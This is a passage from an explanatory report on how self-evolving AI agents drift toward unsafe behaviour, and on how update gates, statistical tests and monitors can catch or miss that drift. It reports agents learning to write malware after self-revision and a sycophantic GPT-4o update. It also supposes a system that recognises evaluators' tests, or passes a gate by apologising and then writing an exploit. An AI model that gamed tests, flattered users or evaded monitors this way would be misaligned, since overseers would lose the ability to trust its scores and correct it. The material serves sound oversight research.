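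Deleting a bad experience may not help once an agent has turned it into a skill. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which safety checks detected 98.5% of poisoned task records but only 11.4% of the skills that an agent had extracted from them. After the researchers deleted the records, 80% of the attacks that had worked through those skills still worked.

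The evidence is weaker for tools that agents write themselves. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool written for the first task could be dangerous in the second. One agent wrote a tool to unpack archive files and then used it on an archive that might overwrite system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. This shows that the agents reused their mistakes, but it doesn't show that reuse made them less safe, because the researchers report no comparison with agents that wrote a new tool each time, and a frozen model also writes insecure code.

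The researchers did compare workflows, the sequences of steps that agents follow, before and after revision. A system using Qwen2.5-72B revised its own workflow 20 times to get better at programming. Its refusal rate for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and its attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final workflow generated three answers and picked the best. Although this looked harmless, it often meant picking the most detailed answer, and the most detailed malware was also the most harmful.

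### Can bad habits spread between agents?

Lin and colleagues argue that if agents share a memory, a single compromised agent could spread harmful knowledge to the others. Their tests show only that all 40 malicious instructions they tried on one agent, Hermes, persisted within it.

The experiment by Mao and colleagues comes close to showing that harmful behavior can spread between agents. The new session kept only a folder of exported skill files from the old one, and those files were enough to cause harm. Another user's agent would probably behave in much the same way if it loaded the same folder, but the researchers measured transfer between sessions, not between agents that share a memory.

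Gong and colleagues warn that similar failures in related systems don't prove that the problem spread from one to another. Two agents might both write insecure scripts because they run on the same model. To show transmission, researchers have to trace what passed between the systems and test the recipients separately. There is better evidence of spread through training data. Gong and colleagues cite work in which one model's trait passed to another through data that never explicitly mentioned the trait.

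OpenAI saw a harmless habit spread through its products. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality that was instructed to use playful language. OpenAI explains in *Where the goblins came from* that it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures when it trained the model for this personality. According to Particle News, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of traffic but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. The remaining third of uses occurred in conversations with other settings.

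OpenAI found the problem because employees kept noticing mentions of goblins, not because an evaluation failed. It then used its coding agent to compare training outputs that mentioned creatures with outputs that didn't. Gizmodo reports that this led to a single reward signal that scored the creature answers higher. The habit had spread because later training included some of those answers. OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 still had the habit, so the company also instructed its coding agent never to talk about goblins. A more dangerous habit could spread the same way, although testers would be more likely to look for it.

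### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and soon withdrew it. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI later published an account of how the update had passed its review. The company had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the new reward weakened the one that had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

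Automated evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured it. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it released the update anyway. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes the user complaints that followed. OpenAI changed the model's instructions as a stopgap, then restored the earlier version.

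Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its testers' impressions. That is fair in hindsight, but we don't know how often testers had the same vague feeling that something was off about updates that turned out fine, so it's hard to judge how strong a warning it was. The A/B test had a more basic flaw, which was that it measured whether users liked the answers, and users tend to like sycophancy, at least at first.

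### How large is typical drift?

These results can't be meaningfully averaged because, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns, their rates measure different outcomes. For example, a 14-point rise in harmful web tasks can't be compared directly with a 13.1% chance of harm during ordinary work. Most of the situations tested are also rare in normal use. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, GPT-4o's rise from 37% to 51% on BrowserART would mean 14 more harmful actions in every 100,000 requests. That could still be too many, but it is a much smaller increase than 14 percentage points.

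The fine-tuning experiments used small models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and several of the memory experiments used planted bad examples or tasks where trouble was likely. Mao and colleagues kept only types of task that had already produced an unsafe skill or behaviour in a trial run. Such experiments are good for finding how a system can go wrong, but they can't show how often it does. The results from Zhao and colleagues are probably the best guide to ordinary use, because their main experiments used harmless tasks and included large commercial models. But the lessons came from simulated websites and households, and none of the runs lasted much beyond 800 steps.

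Cases from companies involve real updates, but outsiders can't use them to work out what fraction of updates cause trouble. The GPT-4o update, which reached an enormous number of people, became famous because it failed, and developers rarely publish detailed accounts of updates that changed nothing important.

The direction of drift is more predictable than its size. When developers or agents select changes only for performance, the system usually becomes more willing to carry out harmful requests. Stored safety examples and memories of refusals can prevent much of this, but they usually make the system less helpful. An evaluator who knows only that CodeBot has spent six months saving lessons from completed jobs should expect it to refuse less often than it did in January, but has no good basis for estimating how much less. To estimate that, a developer would have to run the same safety tests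 on every update and publish all the results, including the unremarkable ones. Cursor already runs test suites on each new version of Composer, so it may have much of the data.

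## Testing every update before it takes effect

Cursor uses its test suites as an update gate, a rule that an update takes effect only if it passes a stated test. Users keep the current version until a new one passes. Evaluators test the updated version itself, so they don't have to predict its behaviour from the old version's.

Gates also exist for agents that edit their own software. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called MOSS. It tests each modification against failures from earlier use, asks the user for approval, and can restore the old version if the new one fails its health checks.

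If every version passed a good enough test before anyone used it, it wouldn't matter much that old test results no longer apply. The case for relying on constraints therefore depends heavily on premise 4, that testing and monitoring can't keep up with the changes.

### How much testing each version needs

This table applies the rule of three, at 95% confidence, to one version and to the 870 versions Composer could go through in six months.

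| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests per version | Clean tests for 870 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.6 million |
| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 130 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 2.6 trillion |

If each test is one short answer that takes a second, a single machine could finish the first row's 3,000 tests in 50 minutes, well within Cursor's five-hour cycle, and nine machines could finish the second row's 150,000 within that cycle. But agents carry out much longer tasks. If each test took an hour, the second row would require 30,000 copies of CodeBot running for the whole five hours, and someone would then have to judge 150,000 pieces of work.

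The third row is roughly aviation's standard for catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical testing can't establish reliability at such levels. They extend this conclusion to fault-tolerant software, in which several separately written programs do the same job, and to models that extrapolate from how failure rates fall as engineers fix bugs.

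Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that evaluators can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims about reliability. For example, if an evaluator starts out thinking every failure rate is equally plausible and then sees 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is only 50%.

These results are about rare disasters. A gate can still block updates that make CodeBot's ordinary code worse. It can also block updates that double the rate at which CodeBot helps with exploits, if evaluators test exploit requests separately.

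Testing takes much more computing when each user has a separate version. In Chan's scenario of company models that produce 720,000 new versions a day, running 3,000 one-second tests on each version would occupy 25,000 machines around the clock, and ruling out a failure rate of one in 50,000 would take 1.25 million machines.

Evaluators could avoid most of this testing by sampling versions at random. If they send one typical request to each of 3,000 randomly chosen users' versions and see no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the average failure rate across all versions is below 0.1%, however many versions there are. But one user in 2,000 could still have a version that fails every time. The sample can therefore support a decision about a learning method that all the versions share, but it can't rule out constant failure for any particular user.

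### Small losses that add up

Developers also have to decide what counts as passing. They could use non-inferiority, a standard from drug trials under which a new treatment passes if it is worse than the old one by no more than a margin set in advance. For CodeBot, the margin might be 2 percentage points on the share of exploit requests that it refuses. This standard is weaker than requiring every update to beat the current version on every measure, which would block many useful updates, or to equal it exactly, which no finite test can prove.

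The margin applies afresh to every update, so small losses can add up. Even if every test is accurate, twenty updates could each lower the refusal rate by 2 points and pass, but together lower it by 40 points, from 98% to 58%. Wei and colleagues give the general rule that the total loss on an old task can be as large as the sum of the losses allowed at each step.

Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether it would affect diagnostic software whose maker could release updates under rules agreed in advance. Their simulated software classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it is at most 5 percentage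 points worse than a reference version on each measure and better on at least one.

The choice of reference version matters a great deal. Two simple policies are Baseline, which compares every update with the first approved version, and Reset, which compares it with the latest approved one. Feng and colleagues tested these policies in two situations, with 50 simulated runs of each. In the first, the software slowly gets worse. Each proposed version is 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures switch places with each proposal, so every proposal is acceptable compared with the version before it. In the second, the proposed versions improve for 15 periods and then alternate between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the software's sensitivity at the end of each run. Its specificity was almost the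 same.

| Policy | Gradual decline | Alternating improvement and decline |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Baseline (compare with first) | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset (compare with latest) | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| aACP-BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

When the decline was gradual, Reset approved about nine updates and lost about 7 points on both measures. Baseline stopped after one or two updates because comparison with the first version soon revealed the losses.

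Baseline did badly in the other situation because its standard never rose. Once the software had improved by 10 points, an update could lose most of the gain and still be better than the first version. Baseline approved about 42 updates there, many of them worse than the version they replaced, while Reset approved about three.

### Limiting errors over many tests

Tests also make mistakes by chance, and these accumulate even if the margin is zero. If 100 harmful updates each have a 5% chance of passing, independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes is

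1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

The two policies in the last rows of the table deal with both problems. Under aACP-BAC (aACP stands for automatic algorithmic change protocol), an update must be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The policy runs the comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure. The first version always remains a reference, which prevents creep, and so does the best version, which protects later gains.

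The bad approval count (BAC) is the number of approved updates that are unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. In these simulations, Feng and colleagues limited the expected count to 0.2 in any window of 15 periods. Each update's tests use up part of this allowance, and the policy recovers that part when the tests drop out of the window. Over 200 periods, this guarantee would still permit nearly three bad approvals on average. An infinite window would give a lifetime guarantee, but the policy would never recover any allowance, and its tests would become so strict that hardly any update passed.

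The other policy, aACP-BABR, restores some of the allowance whenever an update proves better than the latest benchmark, and that update then becomes the new benchmark. The policy limits the ratio of bad approvals to these proven improvements. A limit on the ratio of bad approvals to all approvals would be easy to cheat, because a company could lower the ratio by switching back and forth between two equivalent versions.

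In each situation, both policies performed nearly as well as the better of the two simple policies. Their main drawback was delay. When the developer kept retraining on more and more data, aACP-BAC and immediate approval of every update ended with almost the same accuracy. But specificity averaged over the whole run was 85.8% with aACP-BAC and 92.8% with immediate approval, so patients would have spent longer with inferior software under aACP-BAC.

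The guarantees hold only if each test has its stated error rate. Feng and colleagues meet this condition by using only new data and assuming that the patient population stays the same. When they simulated a population in which the better of two versions kept changing, aACP-BAC approved versions because they had recently looked good, and specificity ended at 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for software that never changed. They suggest that experts could fully review the software every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between, which is similar to how examiners deal with pilots.

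### When the population changes

A strict approval policy suits a volatile population and a quick one suits a stable population, but nobody knows in advance which kind of population they will have. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) therefore proposes learning the approval policy from experience. The method, called L2A, runs several policies side by side, from one that approves almost everything to one that approves nothing. After each period it gives more weight to policies whose choices led to fewer errors.

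The software can also abstain and leave a case to a doctor, which counts as a fixed loss. One of the policies always abstains, so L2A can fall back on it when the others do badly. Feng proves an upper limit on the software's average expected loss, and the method's settings can be chosen so that this limit is the loss from abstaining plus a margin. The proof allows the population to react to each approval. But it assumes a known limit on how much any version's error can change from one period to the next, and correct answers for a random sample of cases in every period.

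In simulations of 50 periods, the best fixed policy depended on the situation. Repeated statistical tests worked well in a stable population but badly in one that changed each time such a test approved an update. A version of L2A with 12 policies matched or beat the best of the four fixed policies in all four simulations.

Feng also tried L2A on the records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients treated over ten years, to predict deaths in hospital. The first model's average loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every quarterly update would have kept the average at 0.075, and L2A kept it at about 0.08. In a second task, predicting star ratings from the text of Yelp restaurant and shop reviews, the average error of a model that never changed rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Repeated tests were the best policy there, and L2A did almost as well.

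Abstaining would work for CodeBot when it could pass the request to the security team. Correct labels would be harder to get, because a security flaw in its code may go unnoticed for years. The guarantee also covers average loss, so CodeBot could have one terrible month in an otherwise good year and still meet it.

### How a test wears out

All of these policies need new test data, but developers usually keep the same test suite for some time. Suppose a developer runs 100 candidate versions of CodeBot on the same 500 test prompts, and each version handles 80% of all possible requests correctly, though not the same ones. Chance alone will give their scores a standard deviation of about 1.8 points around 80%, and the highest score will typically be around 84.5%. The developer adopts that version although it is no better than the others. If the next candidates are variations on it, they start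 with its lucky successes, and repeating the process gradually makes CodeBot better at those 500 prompts than at requests in general.

This can happen even if the prompts stay secret, because each pass or fail reveals a little about them. Wei and colleagues point out that keeping the test secret and correcting for the number of comparisons don't solve the problem, since later candidates still depend on earlier results. They note that Self-Harness, a system that lets agents revise their own software, reuses its held-out tasks in this way. Fresh tasks would be the simplest solution, but for CodeBot someone has to write them and decide what counts as a good answer.

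The reusable holdout, a method that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, lets a developer use the same test for longer. The developer keeps an open set of prompts for everyday use and a hidden set. A program compares each candidate's scores on the two. If they roughly agree, the program reports only the open score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden prompts. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these disagreements, the developer needs new hidden prompts, so the hidden set wears out faster when candidates often overfit to the open one.

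A developer can also invalidate a test without changing the system. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a team that watches a reliability figure and ships the system when the figure looks good enough. Because the figure varies by chance, it will look good enough sooner or later, so the usual 5% error rate no longer applies. That rate holds only if the team decides beforehand how many tests to run.

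Some tests remain valid however often the developer checks the results, and they work like a bet. The developer starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and repeatedly compares the new version with the old one on the same task. If the new version wins, the money grows by 20%, and if it loses, the money shrinks by 20%. When the new version is no better, the bet doesn't make money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore accept the update as soon as the total reaches 20, which takes at least 17 wins. This guarantee requires that a version that is no better has no advantage in the next comparison, whatever happened in the earlier ones. A low average success rate isn't enough, because if the version's results all depend on the same hidden circumstance, it could win every comparison by luck.

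Once a system has earned a certificate of this kind, it keeps it even if it later starts failing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports checking this in its own software by putting an already certified process through 340 consecutive failures. The statistics are sound because the certificate concerns evidence gathered earlier, but an operator who thought it described the present system would be badly misled.

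### Systems that learn from being tested

A test can also change CodeBot if it keeps notes. After a thousand suspicious requests in a row, CodeBot might record that requests worded in a certain way come from evaluators and that refusing them earns good ratings. Its next test score would then show how well it recognises tests. The version that finished the test would also differ from the one that started it, so it would be unclear which version had passed.

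Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy and deleting it afterwards, so that the version in use has no memory of the test. This isn't possible when developers test on real users, as OpenAI did in its A/B tests of GPT-4o, unless they also discard what the system learned from those users.

Deleting copies doesn't remove all of the influence. If an agent proposes hundreds of changes to itself and only the ones that pass survive, the gate selects for passing, even if the agent remembers none of the tests. Changes that exploit a flaw in the test can therefore survive. Suppose CodeBot's gate counts any answer that begins with an apology as a refusal. A change that makes CodeBot apologise and then write the exploit would pass, and it might even be more popular with users. Wei and colleagues warn that this kind of exploitation can happen even when the agent can't edit the final assessment.

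### Certifying the procedure

A developer who can't certify every version might still certify the procedure that produces them. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes a class of learning methods for this purpose, called Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2019. The user sets a limit on undesirable behaviour and the level of confidence required that the result stays within it. A typical algorithm uses part of its data to find a promising new version and the rest to test that version against the limit. If the version fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the operator can keep the existing system.

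For example, the limit for CodeBot might be that it helps with at most 2% of exploit requests, with 95% confidence. If the safety data contain only 100 such requests, the true rate could still be as high as 3% even if CodeBot helps with none of them, so the algorithm returns no new version. With 150 requests and no failures, it can return one. The algorithm therefore withholds an update when there is too little evidence that it is safe, whereas ordinary training always produces a new version.

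An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would also qualify as Seldonian, so the label doesn't show that an algorithm is useful. The guarantee assumes that the safety data resemble future requests, and some versions of the method use only approximate confidence limits. The guarantee also applies to each run separately, so over 100 runs at 95% confidence, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe update could again reach 99.4% unless the developer makes the individual tests stricter. Keeping the existing system helps only if that system is still safe, and the frozen CodeBot with the flawed encryption library was not.

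### Gödel machines with statistics in place of proofs

A more ambitious idea is to let the system change anything about itself, as long as it first proves that the change is worthwhile. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system in *Goedel Machines* (2003). The machine could rewrite its own axioms or even its goals, but it could adopt new goals only if they were provably better by the standard of the old ones. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for a system like CodeBot, because they would need a precise model of its users and its billions of weights.

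*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system can propose changes by any method. For a proposal's final test, the developer fixes the candidate, the scoring method and the permitted chance of error before drawing the test data. A candidate that passes replaces the current version, and the next proposals start from it. Each test's permitted chance of error counts towards the total, even if the candidate fails.

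The permitted chance of error shrinks with each attempt. For a lifetime total of 5%, attempt number *k* might get

5% ÷ [*k* × (*k* + 1)]

which is 2.5% for the first attempt, about 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. However many attempts there are, these never add up to more than 5%. The chance that the system ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement is therefore at most 5%, even if each proposal depends on everything that happened before. Sengupta points out that an alternative schedule, which declines more slowly, requires the developer to fix the number of attempts in advance, and a self-modifying agent has no natural limit.

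The shrinking allowance looks expensive but mostly isn't. According to Wu and colleagues, one simple test needs at most about

2 ÷ gain² × (√ln(1/*a*) + √ln(1/*b*))²

comparisons between the old and new versions, where *a* is the permitted chance of accepting a change that doesn't help and *b* is the chance of missing one that does. With *b* at 20%, detecting a gain of 10 percentage points takes about 1,800 comparisons if *a* is 5%. On the shrinking schedule, it takes about 3,300 at the tenth attempt and 5,700 at the 870th. Small gains are the real expense. Detecting a gain of 1 point takes a hundred times as many comparisons, or about 570,000 at the 870th attempt.

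If the developer doesn't increase the number of comparisons, the gate starts to reject almost every change. In one calculation with at most 512 comparisons, a change with a real gain of 10 points had a 29% chance of passing a test with *a* at 5%. Its chance fell to less than 5% on the tenth attempt and about 1% on the fortieth. Even the best test limited to those 512 comparisons could not raise the chance on the tenth attempt above 15%.

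### What the gates achieved in experiments

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that calculates integrals, with 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each. When a quick screening test decided which changes to adopt, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that didn't help. With the full method, none did, and the program's final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but testing took about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary gate that tested every change at the 5% level also made no errors, and it needed slightly fewer evaluations than the full method. In another set of simulations, the full method made fewer errors than the ordinary gate, but nearly all the extra errors it prevented were adoptions of changes that had no effect. It also missed useful changes, and the system ended up worse than with the ordinary gate.

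There is only a brief demonstration with a real learning system, a small image classifier. The gate adopted one retrained version, which was 11.9 points more accurate on the test images, and rejected the next. The rejected version had gained 0.4 points on the images used to select it, but in 25,000 fresh draws it corrected 401 of the current version's errors and made 405 new ones. Each final test took about half a minute, while all the training took about four hours, so testing can add little time when a computer can mark the answers. Wu and colleagues no longer count several of their earlier experiments as certified improvements, because the error limits in their own graphs didn't support the decisions to accept the updates.

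The images for both tests came from the same fixed pool, and some appeared in both. This overlap is legitimate as long as each test's images are drawn at random after the candidate is finalized, but the certificate then describes accuracy only on that pool.

The guarantee also requires the system to keep the same goal throughout and to install exactly the version that passed. Most importantly, the system must be unable to alter the test, the test data or the record of how much of the allowed error it has used up. So even this guarantee depends on a constraint, because something other than the system's own good behaviour has to protect these. It also covers only average performance, so a CodeBot that wrote better code on almost every task but inserted a flaw after a rare phrase would pass.

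### Gates that eventually stop accepting changes

Cai and colleagues study a gate that separates tasks the current version fails from tasks it already does well. An update must improve the first group by more than it could have harmed the second. If CodeBot fails 20% of its tasks and the gate allows an average change of 2 points on the other 80%, the update could lower the overall score by 1.6 points. Gains on the failed tasks must raise it by more than that, plus an allowance for measurement error. The guaranteed gains add up over successive updates, with a stated probability, if users' tasks stay the same and the developer collects new reference data after each change.

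This gate can't accept any updates once CodeBot's score is above about 98%, because less than 2 points remain to be gained and the gate assumes that each update causes a full 2-point loss. It would therefore reject any good updates that remain. Cai and colleagues show that a gate that measures each candidate's actual losses can keep accepting updates beyond that point. As the score approaches 100%, however, the remaining gains shrink, and confirming them takes more and more testing.

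The statistical Gödel machine can halt for a different reason. Wu and colleagues prove that if the lifetime chance of error and, roughly speaking, the evidence from any single test are each capped, the system will almost certainly adopt only finitely many changes. The proof doesn't usefully predict when the last change will happen. With 512 comparisons per attempt, its upper limit on the number of changes has more than 150 digits.

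A developer can keep the system learning by gathering more evidence for each test, or by accepting a guarantee that covers only a limited period, as with the 15-period window. Giving CodeBot a new 5% allowance every January would let it keep changing, but the chance of at least one bad update over ten years could reach 40% if the years were independent, and 50% if they weren't.

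## Monitoring and forecasting behaviour during use

Sooner or later a gate will let a bad update through. A monitor is meant to catch the problem by watching the system in use and raising an alarm or intervening. Premise 4 is that monitoring, like testing, can't keep up with a changing system. Whether that is true depends mostly on how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm and how much harm the system does in the meantime.

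*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general method. Each completed interaction gets a score, which could be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, or a measure of refusals, invented facts or corrections from users. The monitor combines the scores into a running statistic and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. The threshold determines how often false alarms occur.

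### Looking as often as one likes

If an operator recalculates CodeBot's failure rate every morning with an ordinary 95% confidence interval, one of the intervals will eventually exclude the true rate, even if CodeBot has not changed. The team that kept checking a reliability figure until it looked good enough had the same problem.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, solve it with a different kind of interval. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. The operator can therefore look at any time and stop for any reason. For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, one of the simplest versions is

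observed rate ± 0.85 × √[(ln ln(2*n*) + 0.72 ln(10.4/*α*)) ÷ *n*]

where *n* is the number of observations and *α* is the permitted chance of error. After 10,000 requests with *α* at 5%, this gives a margin of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with at most 1 point for an ordinary interval. Howard and colleagues also have a version that stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval over a very large range of sample sizes. For rare failures, an operator would want a version that takes account of how little the outcomes vary, because a margin of 2.1 points is useless for a failure rate of 0.1%.

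These intervals do not require independent observations or a constant failure rate, which matters for a system that learns. If the rate changes, they estimate its average so far.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence sequences to build an alarm that ignores harmless changes. Evaluators calculate an upper limit on the failure rate before release and choose a tolerance. During use, the monitor keeps updating a lower limit on the failure rate, and raises an alarm if

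lower limit in use > upper limit before release + tolerance

If the upper limit for CodeBot was 1.2% in January and the company tolerates another 0.5 points, the alarm goes off once there is strong evidence that the rate is above 1.7%. The operator can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Shifting the digits sideways or up and down was the only distortion that consistently did serious damage to the network's accuracy, although it arguably looks the mildest to a person. A monitor that measured how strange the images looked could easily have missed it.

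Because the limit applies to the average since monitoring began, this alarm reacts more slowly the longer the system has been monitored. Suppose CodeBot fails on 0.1% of its first million requests and on 0.2% after that. After another 100,000 requests, the average is only about 0.11%. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a standard remedy, which is to start a new test at every request and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. If each test has a chance *δ* of ever raising a false alarm, false alarms will be at least 1/*δ* requests apart on average. The operator must then expect a false alarm eventually, but the newer tests don't average recent failures with years of good results.

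### How long an alarm takes

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method E. S. Page published in 1954, is designed to detect changes quickly. Suppose CodeBot's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. A failure is twice as likely at the new rate, so each failure adds ln 2, or 0.69, to a running score. A success is slightly less likely at the new rate, so each success subtracts 0.001. The score never goes below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. At the old rate, 1,000 requests contain one failure on average and lower the score by about 0.31. At the new rate, they contain two and raise it by about 0.39.

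The average rise per request after the change, here 0.000387, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new outcomes and the old. It measures how much information each request provides about the change. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms have to be very rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ information per observation

and that CUSUM achieves it, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. With one false alarm per million requests, this gives

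ln(1,000,000) ÷ 0.000387 ≈ 36,000 requests

In that time CodeBot would fail about 72 times, which is 36 more than at the old rate.

The formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare, so the delay can be shorter than 36,000 requests. That figure is roughly the delay if the operator sets the threshold at ln(1,000,000), which guarantees an average of at least a million requests between false alarms and in practice gives far more. A CUSUM tuned to an average of exactly one false alarm per million requests would have a delay of about 12,000 requests, with about 12 extra failures.

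The size of the rise matters even more. With the simple threshold, and a monitor designed for the right size of rise, the formula gives:

| Failure rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests before the alarm | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 2.9 million | 290 |
| 0.2% | 36,000 | 36 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 |

The smallest rise does the most damage before anyone notices it. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds the same pattern for its own method, which detects more harmful changes sooner. This is a problem for monitoring gradual drift, since a CodeBot that slowly learns to refuse less may never produce a jump that is easy to detect.

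The length of these delays in days depends on how many requests the system receives. At Cursor Tab's 400 million requests a day, 36,000 requests would take about eight seconds. A company that sends CodeBot 200 requests a day would need six months. If each customer's CodeBot learns separately, a vendor can pool the data and quickly detect a rise that affects all of them, but it may take six months to detect one that affects a single company.

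If the failures are bad code suggestions that programmers reject, 36 extra ones hardly matter, but even one is too many if it gives a criminal a working exploit or if CodeBot deletes a customer database. Even when such failures are rarer, the simple threshold allows just as many extra ones before it detects a doubling. If the rate doubles from one in 50,000 to one in 25,000, it still allows about 36, though over 1.8 million requests. For harm of this kind, something has to check each action before it takes effect, and a check that can block an action constrains the system as well as monitoring it.

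### When the monitor can't see the failures

These calculations assume that someone reliably labels every failure as soon as it happens. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows labels to arrive late, but the monitor can't react until they do, and labels for hidden security flaws take a long time to arrive.

Operators often use another AI model as a judge instead. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers. When the true failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the share of answers it flags rises only from 1.09% to 1.18%. Each answer provides less than a tenth as much information, so detecting the doubling takes about 390,000 requests rather than 36,000.

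The judge can also change. If it started to flag 1.1% of good answers, the total would rise slightly more than if CodeBot's failure rate had doubled. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system it judges. It also compares ways of detecting drift in the judge. A rolling test, which the paper describes as the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another. A test that remains valid under continuous checking kept false alarms within its limit.

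Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, shows how much slower a real detector can be than the theoretical minimum. The detectors monitored a model's output as it wrote, to detect when it started making things up. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detector took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught, but no detector caught even a third of all cases. Including missed cases, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The gap arose mainly because the detector's score captured less than a quarter of the information in its inputs. This is one preprint by an independent researcher, on one dataset, but it gives reason not to treat the formula as a description of an actual monitor.

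### Forecasting what a system will become

Even a perfect alarm sounds only after failures have started. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to predict failures beforehand. They propose describing a system by a behavioural profile, a fairly short list of its capabilities and propensities, much as psychologists describe people by traits. The profile leaves out specific facts the system has learned and the tools it can use, although both can matter a great deal. For example, if CodeBot has a password in its notes, the profile won't include it.

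The evaluators would first build a sandbox to put a learning system through a long period of simulated use before release. They could write the requests themselves, which allows systematic tests and attacks. They could also simulate users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its own next step. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection. Many copies would go through different histories in parallel, each learning the same way as the real product. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch learning off, test each copy, and record how its profile had changed.

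This would show which profiles the system can reach and how often ordinary use leads to a bad one. It would also produce training data for the other half of the proposal, a predictive monitor. Each training example would combine the system's state at some point, the interactions that followed, and the profile evaluators later measured. An ordinary machine-learning model could learn from these examples to forecast, for instance, that a CodeBot with 40 notes about approved exploit work is likely to stop refusing within a month. The monitor should include a measure of uncertainty with each forecast and report when a system is becoming harder to predict or when its inputs look like an attack. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a small-scale precedent by Eric Bigelow and colleagues, who used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within one conversation.

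Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the sandbox to matter more than the monitor for ordinary drift, because it shows where typical use leads. They would rely more on the monitor against an attacker, because an attacker won't follow a typical path.

I find the proposal sensible, but its value depends on how realistic the simulated histories are. If 300 random histories all end well, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such histories end badly. That could still mean up to 100 bad outcomes among 10,000 customers, and the bound doesn't apply to customers whose work is unlike anything in the simulation.

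### Chaos and attractors

Pacchiardi and colleagues also identify two obstacles that could defeat the forecasts, both from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

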